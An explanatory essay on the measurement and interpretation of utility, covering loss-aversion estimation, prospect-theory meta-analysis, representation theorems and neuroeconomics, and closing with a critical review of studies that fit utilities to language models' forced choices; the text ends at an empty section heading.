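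More answers also help, particularly answers to different questions. Sixty distinct choices were at least as informative as 15 choices repeated four times, even for measuring consistency. With the best set, about 180 choices reduced the expected error in α to 5%.

### When the questions change and the person does not

Real people do not follow prospect theory exactly, which makes the choice of questions more important. Suppose someone weighs gains and losses equally but finds gambling a bother, so they only accept a bet if the possible gain is at least $5 more than the possible loss. In coin tosses with losses of about $5, this person is indifferent when the gain is $10, so a model without a bias term estimates a λ of 2. With losses of about $20, they are indifferent when the gain is $25, so the estimate falls to 1.25 even though their preferences are the same.

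A bias term would solve this particular problem, but Neil Stewart, Emina Canic and Timothy Mullett argued in 2020 that others remain. A fitted model omits some of what drives choices, and its parameter estimates partly reflect those omitted factors. The size of this effect depends on which gambles are in the set. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2021) summarises this argument and applies it to λ.

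Researchers took a large set of real choices, divided it at random and estimated each person's λ from each half. Whether people ranked near the top, middle or bottom on one half, they could rank almost anywhere on the other. The researchers also calculated how far the ranks would have moved if inconsistent choosing were the only cause. They would have moved a good deal, but less than they actually did. The rest of the instability came from differences between the gambles in the two halves, even though both halves came from the same collection.

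This is stronger evidence against interpreting λ as a trait than the coin-toss simulations are. Asking more questions of the same kind would reduce the sampling error in those simulations, but it would not correct a misspecified model.

### Can loss aversion disappear?

Walasek and Stewart had themselves compared λ across different sets of tosses. In 2015 they reported that changing the range of gains and losses could make people loss-averse, neutral or the reverse of loss-averse. This challenged the usual view, as they describe it in *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses*, that loss aversion is a stable trait.

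They had predicted the result from decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have seen recently. A gain of £10 is larger than half of the gains in an experiment where they run up to £20, but larger than only a quarter where they run up to £40. So a coin toss to win or lose £10 should seem attractive when gains run up to £20 and losses up to £40, and unattractive when those ranges are swapped.

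André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, objected that people in different conditions had faced different tosses. The estimates therefore lacked measurement invariance, meaning that the same number did not stand for the same thing in every group. When they used only the tosses that appeared in every condition, λ no longer differed significantly. They also simulated three other models in which an amount's value does not depend on the other amounts on offer, and loss aversion still appeared to vanish and reverse. The 2015 pattern could therefore have arisen even if the range had no effect on how people weigh losses against gains.

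Walasek, Mullett and Stewart accepted that the original comparison was flawed. Their best point in reply is that the proportion of people who accepted the shared tosses differed greatly between conditions, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. They also argued that the lack of a difference in λ was weak evidence, because λ is hard to estimate and the shared tosses were fewer and less varied.

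André and de Langhe also noted that as the stakes of the shared tosses rose, rejections increased at the same rate in every condition, which suggests a change in general willingness to gamble and not in loss aversion. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart replied that the task cannot separate the two. In a rejoinder, *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data*, André and de Langhe urged researchers to look for data that only the theory under test predicts.

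The evidence supports part of each side's case. The range of stakes does affect which coin tosses people accept, and simply counting their choices shows this without fitting a model. But nobody has shown from these data that the range changes loss aversion rather than a general reluctance to gamble. Whether loss aversion seems to disappear depends on which parameter the analyst allows to vary.

Other methods may do better than the accept-reject task. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, used a more complex series of choices that separates loss aversion from curvature and probability weighting without assuming particular formulas for them. They found loss aversion at both small and large stakes. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) describes a method that combines prior knowledge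 with each person's answers and lets the amount of noise differ between gains, losses and mixed gambles. Prior knowledge can make an estimate based on few answers more stable, but some of the precision then comes from that knowledge rather than from the person's choices.

### What survives pooling

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combines 812 sets of prospect theory estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. It leaves out loss aversion, which another recent meta-analysis covers, and analyses the remaining parameters jointly because errors in one can affect the others.

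| Parameter | Pooled mean and 95% interval | What the mean implies |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature for gains (0 = none) | 0.33 (0.31 to 0.36) | Doubling a gain multiplies its value by about 1.6 |
| Curvature for losses (0 = none) | 0.29 (0.25 to 0.32) | Doubling a loss makes it about 1.6 times as bad |
| Sensitivity to probability (1 = full) | 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70) | A 5% chance gets a weight of about 12%, and a 95% chance about 88% |
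| Elevation of decision weights (1 = neutral) | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.02) | Little general optimism or pessimism |

Two regularities hold up: each extra dollar matters less than the one before, for both gains and losses, and people respond too weakly to differences in probability. The curvatures for gains and losses are close but significantly different. This small gap again makes the loss-aversion coefficient λ depend on the unit of money. With exponents of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, a λ of 2 in dollars becomes 1.66 in cents.

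The narrow intervals describe the average across studies, and a new study's estimate could fall well outside them. Imai and colleagues estimate a 4.6% chance that a new study would find the opposite curvature for gains, before accounting for the study's design. They estimate a 99.2% chance that it would find reduced sensitivity to probability, but the predicted size of that reduction still varies widely. Differences in methods and participants explain about half of the variation between studies in curvature, but only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity and elevation.

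The best predictor of the estimates was the way researchers asked the questions. Compared with studies that used separate choices between two gambles, studies in which people worked through a list of choices found less curvature, and studies in which people picked one gamble from a menu found more. Prospect theory does not account for such an effect. The studies may also differ in other ways, so these comparisons do not prove that the format caused the difference. Imai and colleagues call for experiments that vary only the format.

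A regularity in choices may also have a different cause from the one the model assumes. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Oprea in which people showed the same insensitivity when the options were just as complicated but involved no risk. In another experiment, by Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider, the insensitivity disappeared when people saw samples of the gambles' outcomes in addition to a full description. If these results hold up, the average of 0.68 partly measures how people handle complicated descriptions, and pooling more studies with similar descriptions would not reveal this.

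### Comparing people and groups

A researcher who finds an average λ of 2.0 in patients and 1.5 in healthy volunteers needs evidence that λ measures the same thing in both groups. Giving everyone the same questions is a start, and Walasek and Stewart consider it essential. This rules out adaptive tests, which choose each question based on a person's earlier answers. Such tests can make an individual's estimate more precise, but they make estimates harder to compare across people.

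Asking two groups the same questions doesn't make their values of λ comparable if the groups make decisions in different ways. Suppose people in one group accept a coin toss only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least $5, and people in the other weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. With losses of about $5, both groups are indifferent at a gain of about $10, and a model without a bias term gives both a λ of about 2. With losses of $20, the first group is indifferent at $25 and the second at $40. A researcher can detect this difference by fitting the model to some of the tosses and predicting each group's answers to others with different stakes. If the predictions fail in either group, comparing the values of λ doesn't show whether one group is more loss averse than the other.

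## Which utility values, if any, are the real ones?

Suppose an analyst could overcome all of these estimation problems. Ann answers as many questions about gambles as the analyst likes, without making a mistake. A utility equal to the square root of the money won fits every answer. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an average utility of 5, half of √100. Since √25 is also 5, Ann is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed $25, even though the toss pays $50 on average.

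*What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) describes a long-running disagreement about what such a curve means. On what we can call the money reading, each extra dollar is worth less to Ann than the one before, and she does not dislike risk itself. Daniel Bernoulli explained people's caution about gambles this way in 1738. On the risk reading, every dollar is worth the same to her, and the curve reflects only her dislike of risk.

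Either way, we can write her utility as g(f(m)), where f(m) is the value of m dollars and g describes how she treats risks to that value. On the money reading, f is the square root and g changes nothing, and on the risk reading the roles are swapped. Choices between money gambles depend only on g(f(m)), so we cannot use them to tell the two readings apart or to rule out a mixture, such as f(m) = m^(3/4) with g(x) = x^(2/3).

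### What a representation theorem proves

One view is that a utility function is just a compact record of someone's preferences, so any function that records the same preferences is equally good, and none has the real values. This view draws support from representation theorems, which prove that utility functions of a certain kind can reproduce any preferences that meet certain conditions.

The best-known theorem is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which has three main conditions. The chooser ranks all gambles consistently. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which one the chooser prefers. If a chooser meets these conditions, there is a utility function, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, such that ranking gambles by their probability-weighted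 average utility gives the chooser's own ranking.

The theorem leaves open how the chooser actually decides. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but keeps his old preferences between actions. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, which no longer describe what he wants. Ruling out this case because no mind could work like that would require a claim about psychology that is not part of the theorem.

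Meacham and Weisberg also doubt that preferences are so closely tied to beliefs and desires in ordinary people. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk, and people give in to temptations that they know are bad for them. These examples count against reading utilities as strengths of desire, but not against using them only to record choices, as an economist might.

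The utilities are also less unique than the theorem implies, because it covers only functions whose values we combine by ordinary averaging. Take a chooser with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C. Replace each utility u with e^u, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and rank gambles by the geometric mean (for a coin toss, the square root of the product of the two numbers). A toss between A and C scores √(7.39 × 1) = 2.72, the same as B, so the chooser is still indifferent between the toss and B. All other rankings of gambles also stay the same. But B, which was halfway between C and A, is now much closer to C than to A.

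We can redescribe beliefs in the same way. *Realism and representations in decision theory* builds on an example the philosopher Lyle Zynda published in 2000. In it, an expected-utility maximiser can also be described as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability and maximising a different quantity. For instance, we could write beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and adjust the decision rule to compensate. This looks like only a change of notation. If so, "B is halfway between C and A" is partly notation too, and the underlying fact is that the chooser is indifferent between B and the toss.

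Other redescriptions concern real differences between people. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the standard theorems assume an outcome has the same utility in all circumstances. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her when it rains because she needs a taxi. She will bet exactly like someone who thinks the chance of rain is two in three and values dollars equally in any weather. A standard theorem would wrongly assign her that person's belief about the chance of rain.

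### Which claims survive rescaling?

Measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent things such as length and temperature, has a test for claims about utilities. A claim is meaningful only if it keeps its truth value under every permitted rescaling, meaning every change that leaves the numbers an equally good representation. For utilities fitted to choices between gambles, the permitted rescalings are

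u′ = a × u + b, with a greater than zero

"A is worth twice B" fails the test, because it is true for (2, 1, 0) and false for (102, 101, 100). "The gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C" passes, because b cancels when we subtract and both gaps are multiplied by a.

We can rescale each person's utilities separately without changing what anyone would choose. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 for Ann and 5, 1 and 0 for Ben. The gap from A to B is 1 for Ann and 4 for Ben, but if we multiply Ann's utilities by 10, her gap becomes 10. So it isn't meaningful to say that Ben cares more than Ann about getting A instead of B. We can still say that B lies halfway from C to A for Ann and only a fifth of the way for Ben, because rescaling doesn't change either fraction. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, think the lack of a fixed zero and unit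 matters little unless someone wants to use utilities to measure satisfaction or well-being.

The data and the choice model determine which rescalings are permitted, so the same claim can be meaningful in one setting and not in another.

| Claim | Error-free rankings | Choices between gambles | Bradley-Terry choices, sensitivity known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
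| The gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C | not meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
| A is worth twice B | not meaningful | not meaningful | not meaningful |
| The gap from A to B is larger for Ben than for Ann | not meaningful | not meaningful | meaningful |

As with the two jars of jam, the comparison between Ben and Ann in the Bradley-Terry column means only that Ben picks A over B more reliably than Ann does, not that he cares more.

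Analysts sometimes write the Bradley-Terry model with strengths instead of utilities. An option's strength is e^u, where u is its utility, and the odds of choosing A over B equal A's strength divided by B's. The only way to change the strengths without changing these odds is to multiply them all by the same positive number, which keeps their ratios the same. "A is 2.72 times as strong as B" therefore means that the odds of choosing A over B are 2.72 to 1. A ratio between two scores in a table of learned scores is meaningful if the scores are strengths but not if they are utilities, and even then it describes only the odds of a choice.

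A meaningful claim about utility can still be ambiguous about value. Ann's utilities for $0, $25 and $100 are 0, 5 and 10, and the two increases stay equal under every permitted rescaling. The last $75 is worth as much to her as the first $25 on the money reading, but three times as much on the risk reading.

### Preferences as states of mind

Thoma writes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers who work on decision theory believe it should explain choices by people's beliefs and desires. This fits mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states and that choices are evidence of them. Behaviourists hold that talk of preferences merely redescribes behaviour. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version of behaviourism in 2008, arguing that two economic theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

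Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also note that the best theories of economic decisions all contain preferences or beliefs in some form. Physicists provisionally accept the particles their best theories require, including ones nobody can observe directly. If economics is a normal science, they argue, economists should provisionally accept preferences too, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

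This argument gives less support to utilities than to preferences. Dietrich and List count something as a commitment of a theory only if it appears in every acceptable version of it. An order of preference passes this test, but a particular zero or unit of utility does not, so a mentalist has no more reason than a behaviourist to think that A is really worth 2. The proviso about doubting the theory also matters, because estimates of loss aversion that change with the questions asked are a reason to doubt that the parameter describes a lasting state of mind.

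Behaviourists have answers to mentalism. A common objection to behaviourism is that choices reveal preferences only if we know the chooser's beliefs. Someone who picks up decaffeinated coffee by mistake doesn't prefer it to ordinary coffee. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that analysts must consider the chooser's mind when they describe the options, but argues that a preference can still be a pattern in choices between options described this way. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues against Dietrich and List that if a preference is defined by the role it plays between a person's circumstances and actions, a claim about preferences is just a claim about how the person is disposed to act. Dietrich and List could answer that the role is only a sign of a mental state and not the whole of it. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed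 preference theory*, rejects the recent defences of behaviourism altogether.

*Preferences* (2019) proposes a middle position, that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and that many different mechanisms could produce. Glass and china, for example, are both fragile though their structures differ. On this account, a preference covers choices the person has never faced, but it needn't correspond to any one kind of internal state.

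The dispute matters less to Ann's case than one might expect, because even a behaviourist has reason to distinguish the money and risk readings. They imply the same choices between gambles but can imply different choices elsewhere.

### Separating the value of money from dislike of risk

We can look for differences in utility in choices that involve no risk. A compensation difference is the amount of some standard good that would make up for receiving the worse of two options. Caradonna (2021) proves in *Preference Regression* that these amounts equal differences in utility, on a suitable scale, if three conditions hold: adding the same amount of the good to both options never changes which is better, more of the good is always better, and enough of it can make up for any worse option.

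Suppose Ann's standard good is free time, and 10 free hours would make up for receiving nothing instead of $100. The two readings then predict different answers about smaller steps.

| Step | Compensation on the money reading | Compensation on the risk reading |
|---|---|---|
| From $0 to $25 | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| From $25 to $100 | 5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| From $0 to $100 | 10 hours | 10 hours |

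Both columns add up, as they must under Caradonna's conditions. If Ann's answers were 5, 5 and 13 hours, her preferences would not fit any value of money plus a constant value per hour. The standard good can't be money, because a dollar is always worth one dollar. Free time may also be unsuitable, since an extra hour probably matters less to someone who already has plenty. The analyst can check this by adding the same number of hours to both options and seeing whether Ann's preference reverses.

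Alaoui and Penta call an ideal good of this kind a yardstick and ask what follows if one exists. They assume that when nothing is uncertain, Ann ranks combinations of money and the yardstick by f(m) + y, where y is the amount of the yardstick. They also assume that having more of the yardstick doesn't affect her choices between money gambles. Increasing y adds the same amount to the input of g for every prize, so g must be a straight line or an exponential curve to keep her ranking of gambles unchanged.

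This creates a problem for the risk reading of the square root. If every dollar had the same value and g were exponential, adding $1,000 to both prizes of a gamble would not change how far below its average Ann values it. But she values a toss between $0 and $100 at $25 less than its average, and a toss between $1,000 and $1,100 at $1,049.40, only 60 cents less than its average. So on Alaoui and Penta's assumptions, each extra dollar must be worth less to her as the sums grow. If the square root holds for unlimited sums, dislike of risk cannot explain any of its curvature, because a risk-averse exponential curve has a ceiling and the square root has none.

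A defender of the risk reading can reject the second assumption and say that Ann minds risk less when she has more of the yardstick. Her choices between gambles when she has different amounts of the yardstick could refute that, though her choices between money gambles alone can't. If Ann's utility for money were exponential, both readings would fit the assumptions, and only evidence such as her compensation differences could tell us which is right.

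The distinction lets Alaoui and Penta explain, without giving up expected utility, why a company that cares only about profit would buy insurance. Such a company can dislike risk even though it gives every dollar the same value, which economists usually take to mean that it must be indifferent to risk.

A yardstick is harder to find for people. Alaoui and Penta suggest an artificial one, the share of a large group of anonymous strangers who each receive a small token. They propose two checks for any candidate good. Its amount should not affect choices between money gambles, and adding the same amount of it to two certain options should never reverse a preference. They prove that if any suitable good exists, every good that passes both checks is suitable, and all of them give the same shape for the value of money. But the checks cannot establish that a suitable good exists.

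Even a perfect yardstick would measure the value of money only in its own units. Suppose the yardstick is time, and Ann would give up 5 hours for $25 while Ben would give up 2. Ann may care more than Ben about the money, or less about the time. To compare them, the analyst has to assume that the yardstick matters equally to both, an assumption Alaoui and Penta call a common normalisation.

### Looking for utility in the brain

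Some neuroscientists hope to measure utility directly. Paul Glimcher, a pioneer of neuroeconomics (the use of brain research to study economic choice), argues that people who obey the axioms of expected utility do so because their brain activity represents how desirable each option is. If he is right, utility is a physical quantity.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from monkeys. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, describes a 1999 experiment in which Glimcher and Michael Platt let monkeys choose between drops of juice by moving their eyes. Activity in part of the parietal cortex varied with the size and probability of the reward. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found neurons in another area, the orbitofrontal cortex, whose activity varied with the value of the juice, regardless of where it appeared or how the monkey moved to get it. Damage to the orbitofrontal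 cortex severely disrupts choice, which suggests that these signals help cause choices.

Such findings are evidence that the chooser really does work with something like utility, which a representation theorem can't provide. Similarly, opening the bank machine would show that there is no teller inside. A firing rate also has a natural zero and unit, so it might seem to make "twice as much utility" meaningful.

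But these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose a neuron fires between 0 and 20 times a second as offers range from 0 to 4 drops of juice, so that 2 drops produce 10 spikes a second. If offers range up to 8 drops and the neuron adapts fully, the same 2 drops produce 5 spikes a second, but the monkey doesn't necessarily value them half as much. To read values from the spikes, a researcher would have to choose a standard range, which is another normalisation.

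Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, doubts that economists should base decision theory on any neural or psychological notion of utility. Fumagalli (2011), in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, had already raised several objections. Researchers have to compare brain activity with choices or reports of satisfaction to find out which neurons carry value, so it is hard to see how they could use the same neurons to correct those choices and reports. Recordings of brain activity also rarely show how many steps the brain takes to compute value or which areas take part.

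It is also unclear which quantity the neurons should match. Economists infer decision utility from choices, while experienced utility is the pleasure or pain that people feel. Experienced utility itself has several versions, including the total over an episode and the level people remember, which tends to be the average of the most intense moment and the end. Suppose a patient feels pain at level 8 for ten minutes. Adding five minutes at level 4 raises the total from 80 to 100 but lowers the remembered level from 8 to 6. One neural signal might follow the total and another the remembered level, and recordings could not establish which should count as true utility.

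Comparing utility between people is no easier. In an example from Fumagalli, Adam says he "really liked" the forbidden fruit, and Eve says she "liked" it. She may have enjoyed it just as much but use strong words less often. A brain signal calibrated on such reports would have the same problem.

*(F)utility Exposed* (2019) adds that even accurate neural measures could not directly inform judgments about welfare or policy. Petracca finds Fumagalli's case compelling and describes another dispute about whether the brain assigns utility to goods or to the actions that obtain them. Glimcher originally favoured actions but has largely accepted the evidence for goods, at least in simple choices between two rewards. The two are harder to separate outside the laboratory. For example, a diner choosing between two wines may pick up the bottles, read the labels and ask for a taste before settling on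 a value for either.

"Futile" is too strong a word if the aim is to learn how people choose. Fumagalli accepts that evidence about dopamine can rule out some accounts of how choosers learn. A brain signal might even be relevant to Ann's case if it tracked how much she values money when nothing is at risk. But researchers would first have to calibrate that signal against something like her answers about free time.

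### Predicting choices in new situations

A more practical proposal is that the real values are those that keep predicting and explaining choices in situations unlike the ones the analyst fitted them to. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, which Dietrich and List discuss, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No utility function over apples fits both choices, because the guest prefers medium to small in the first case and small to medium in the second.

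The guest may like large apples but think it rude to take the largest, or may simply like to avoid the largest item in any set. Both explanations fit the dinner party, but only politeness predicts that the guest will take the largest apple when alone at home. Dietrich and List also cite the economist Peter Wakker, who distinguishes models that merely predict correctly from models whose inner workings match the chooser's. Wakker thinks the first kind is good enough for a fixed range of choices, but the second is more likely to still work when researchers apply it to something new.

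Ann's choices about spending could provide such a test. In Alaoui and Penta's framework, dislike of pure risk plays no part in decisions about saving when the return is certain. Suppose Ann has $100 to spend over two days, and the total value is the sum of the values of each day's spending. On the money reading, spending $50 a day gives a total value of 14.1, against 10 for spending it all on one day, so she should split the money evenly. On the risk reading, every split has the same value. If Ann strongly prefers an even split, her choice is the one the money reading predicts, and the risk reading cannot explain it without a further assumption.

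A successful prediction favours one account over another only if the two make different predictions about the new situation. Equivalent functions always make the same predictions, so testing predictions cannot show which of them is the real one. It also cannot distinguish a person's values from the opposite values paired with a reversed planner. Dietrich and List recommend choosing the more parsimonious account when evidence runs out, but parsimony hardly helps in the reversed-planner case.

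Habits can transfer to new situations just as well as values do. A rater who favours familiar layouts will probably favour them on new topics too, whether or not they would endorse that preference on reflection. Similarly, utilities fitted to a language model could reflect either habits or values, even if they predict its behaviour in other tasks.

Failed predictions are ambiguous as well. If Ann spends $90 on one day and $10 on the other, each extra dollar may still be worth less to her than the one before, because the rent may be due on the expensive day. The analyst would have to find out about the rent before rejecting the square root.

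## Do utilities fitted to language models show what the models value?

Researchers can test whether a language model's fitted utilities predict its behaviour in new situations, because they can ask it thousands of questions and then give it other tasks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue for reading such utilities as values. They found that more capable models make more coherent choices, and concluded that large models have value systems of their own. Their most striking example is that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

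### Fitting and testing the utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 models. They gave each model two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required a one-letter answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

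Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have been impractical, so a program selected about 9,000, prioritising pairs with close estimated utilities and outcomes with few comparisons so far. The researchers then fitted Thurstone's model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome, and treated the mean as the outcome's utility.

The fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's usual choice in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% when the researchers fitted the same utility model to coin flips. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for random choices. A cycle means preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

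The researchers also offered the models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100. In more capable models, the fitted utility of a gamble came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. This is better evidence for the sizes of the gaps between utilities than the fit alone, because the fitting procedure does not force the two values to agree.

Finally, the researchers looked for utilities inside three Llama models. A language model converts a description into long lists of numbers called activations, and a linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of them. Probes trained to predict the fitted utilities did little better than chance in the smallest model, but in the largest they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The largest model's activations therefore contain information about the fitted utilities, but that information may not affect the model's choices.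 Researchers could test whether it does by altering the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the choices change.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the elicitation with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They used four sets of outcomes: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%.

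Good held-out accuracy shows that the answers aren't random and that a single scale predicts new answers in the same format, but it doesn't show why. A program that scored each description by how cheerfully it was worded would also make predictable choices and avoid cycles.

Many of the held-out pairs may also be easy to predict. In the religion set, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three lowest saved one. A rule that counted lives and ignored religion would predict many of those choices, so the 98.6% accuracy on this set is weak evidence of whether a model favours one religion over another. The policy proposals have no such numbers, and accuracy on them was lower but still high, at 92.1%.

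### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

U(N lives) = a × ln(N) + b

Each country has its own a and b. The number of American lives that the model ranks equal to one Japanese life is then

N = e^((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US)

An exchange rate pairs two outcomes that have equal utility, and they stay equal however we shift or rescale the utilities. So the objection to "A is worth twice B" doesn't apply to "ten American lives are worth one Japanese life".

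The curve is more open to objection. If b is 1.15 higher for Japan than for the United States, the exchange rate is about 10 to 1 when a is 0.5 for the United States, and about 99 to 1 when a is 0.25. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it hardly responds to the number of lives.

The exponential also magnifies errors. With a at 0.5, an error of 0.2 in the gap could put the rate anywhere between 6.7 and 14.9. The rate is the same for large and small groups only if both countries have the same a. If a were 0.6 for Japan and still 0.5 for the United States, 100 Japanese lives would equal about 2,500 American ones, a rate of 25 to 1.

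One critic who reran the experiments found that the fitted utilities were sometimes higher for $600,000 than for $800,000, which made the inputs to the curve look unreliable. The paper's lead author replied that such reversals between nearby amounts are noise, that they mostly disappear when the model compares every pair, and that the curves usually fit very well. The researchers had excluded the curves that did not fit well.

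Later evidence supports the author's claim about the swaps. In Zhou and Ackerman's replication, utility almost always rose with the number of people saved within each group, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. Researchers could also test a particular claim without the curve by asking the model to choose between ten American lives and one Japanese life and checking whether its choices split evenly.

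### Does the wording matter?

The same critic made a more damaging change to the questions. The original options mention only the people saved, such as 600 Christians in one option and 500 Muslims in the other. The critic's version adds the cost, so the first option becomes 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead, and the second the reverse. These are GPT-4o's exchange rates under each wording, according to the critic's run:

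| Exchange rate | Original wording | Cost stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups are in the same order in both columns, but the gaps are much smaller in the second. The critic suggested that the models treat the original question as a choice between two pieces of news. If so, their preferences may not reflect how much they value a life. For example, news that an American has survived malaria also implies that an American caught it, which is bad news.

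The lead author answered that terminal illness, unlike malaria, is common everywhere. The researchers had asked models to compare states of the world with a normal baseline, so adding deaths to the options changed those states and could be expected to change the utilities. The author also said that specifying people "who would otherwise die" made little difference.

That may be a fair account of what the original question measures. But trading ten American lives for one Japanese life means letting ten Americans die, and the critic's wording describes that situation more closely. The author also conceded that the models have no single utility function, and reported that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering.

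Wording also affects the claim that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. In a small test, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini ranked benefits to "you" well above benefits to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The model may not have taken the plain "you" to mean an AI.

### Choices that a model has to make

A person who thought two groups of lives equally valuable, or who rejected the question, would still have to answer A or B. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Averaging the two orders treats these answers as an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict held-out choices much better. The researchers concluded that models express indifference by favoring one letter.

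In one example, GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. This suggests that GPT-4o has no strong preference at $3,000, but it doesn't establish exact indifference. A chooser who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,500 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders at $3,500, it would be treating a range of amounts as too close to call, or as not comparable with a car. An exchange rate would then also be a range, and the single published number would not show how wide that range is.

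Another critic objected to the phrase "willing to trade off", which suggests that GPT-4o would give biased advice in a war, favour some nationalities when comparing charities, or accept more deaths among American workers if it ran a company. The experiment tested none of these. The lead author replied that we find it worrying when someone says they hate people from a certain country, even without evidence that they would hurt anyone. That is a good reason to investigate the rankings further, but not to assume that they would guide those decisions.

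### Does one utility hold across contexts?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities stayed stable when they changed the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, or put long, unrelated software logs before the question. Correlations between the versions were high. But exchange rates can be unstable even when the correlation across many outcomes is high. Suppose utilities run from −3 to 3, and one country's utilities shift by 0.3. The correlation hardly changes, but if a is 0.25, the country's exchange rate changes by a factor of 3.3.

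In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead of adding irrelevant text. They told each of five models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared its choices with those it made under a bare prompt. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within categories varied substantially. The median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, which would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1.

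They also asked the models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. In 37% of 300 tests, a model's choices differed significantly between two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with differences in 33 of its 60 tests, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least, with 15. Greater coherence within one format therefore doesn't guarantee greater stability across formats. All five models leaned further towards richer countries with the bare prompt than they did on average across the other contexts.

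A model might choose different examples for a news article and a video script because it is adapting to the audience, without any change in its values. This is plausible, since a writer with settled values would do the same. But the bare prompt is also a context, and it resembles a questionnaire. If a model adapts its answers to the genre, we have no obvious reason to treat its questionnaire answers as the sincere ones.

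Even within one context, different kinds of question can imply different utilities. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for judgments in dollars about flights, apartments and hotels. In one kind of question, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they showed two items with prices and asked how far the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

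Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $420 for another. If the flights cost $250 and $350, the first is worth $50 more than its price to that person and the second $70 more, so the second price could rise by $20 before the person became indifferent. If the model answers $60 when asked directly how much that price could rise, no single dollar utility fits all three answers. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind that remained after they averaged repeated answers.

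The test assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to the person whichever item they buy. A sensible person could violate that assumption after an expensive purchase, although probably not by much for flights at these prices. The study also concerns a model's judgments about someone else's preferences, not its own. Still, it shows that a model's forced choices can be free of cycles and easy to predict while its judgments of amounts imply a different scale, a mismatch that a study with only one question format can miss.

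### Will a model work harder for an outcome it prefers?

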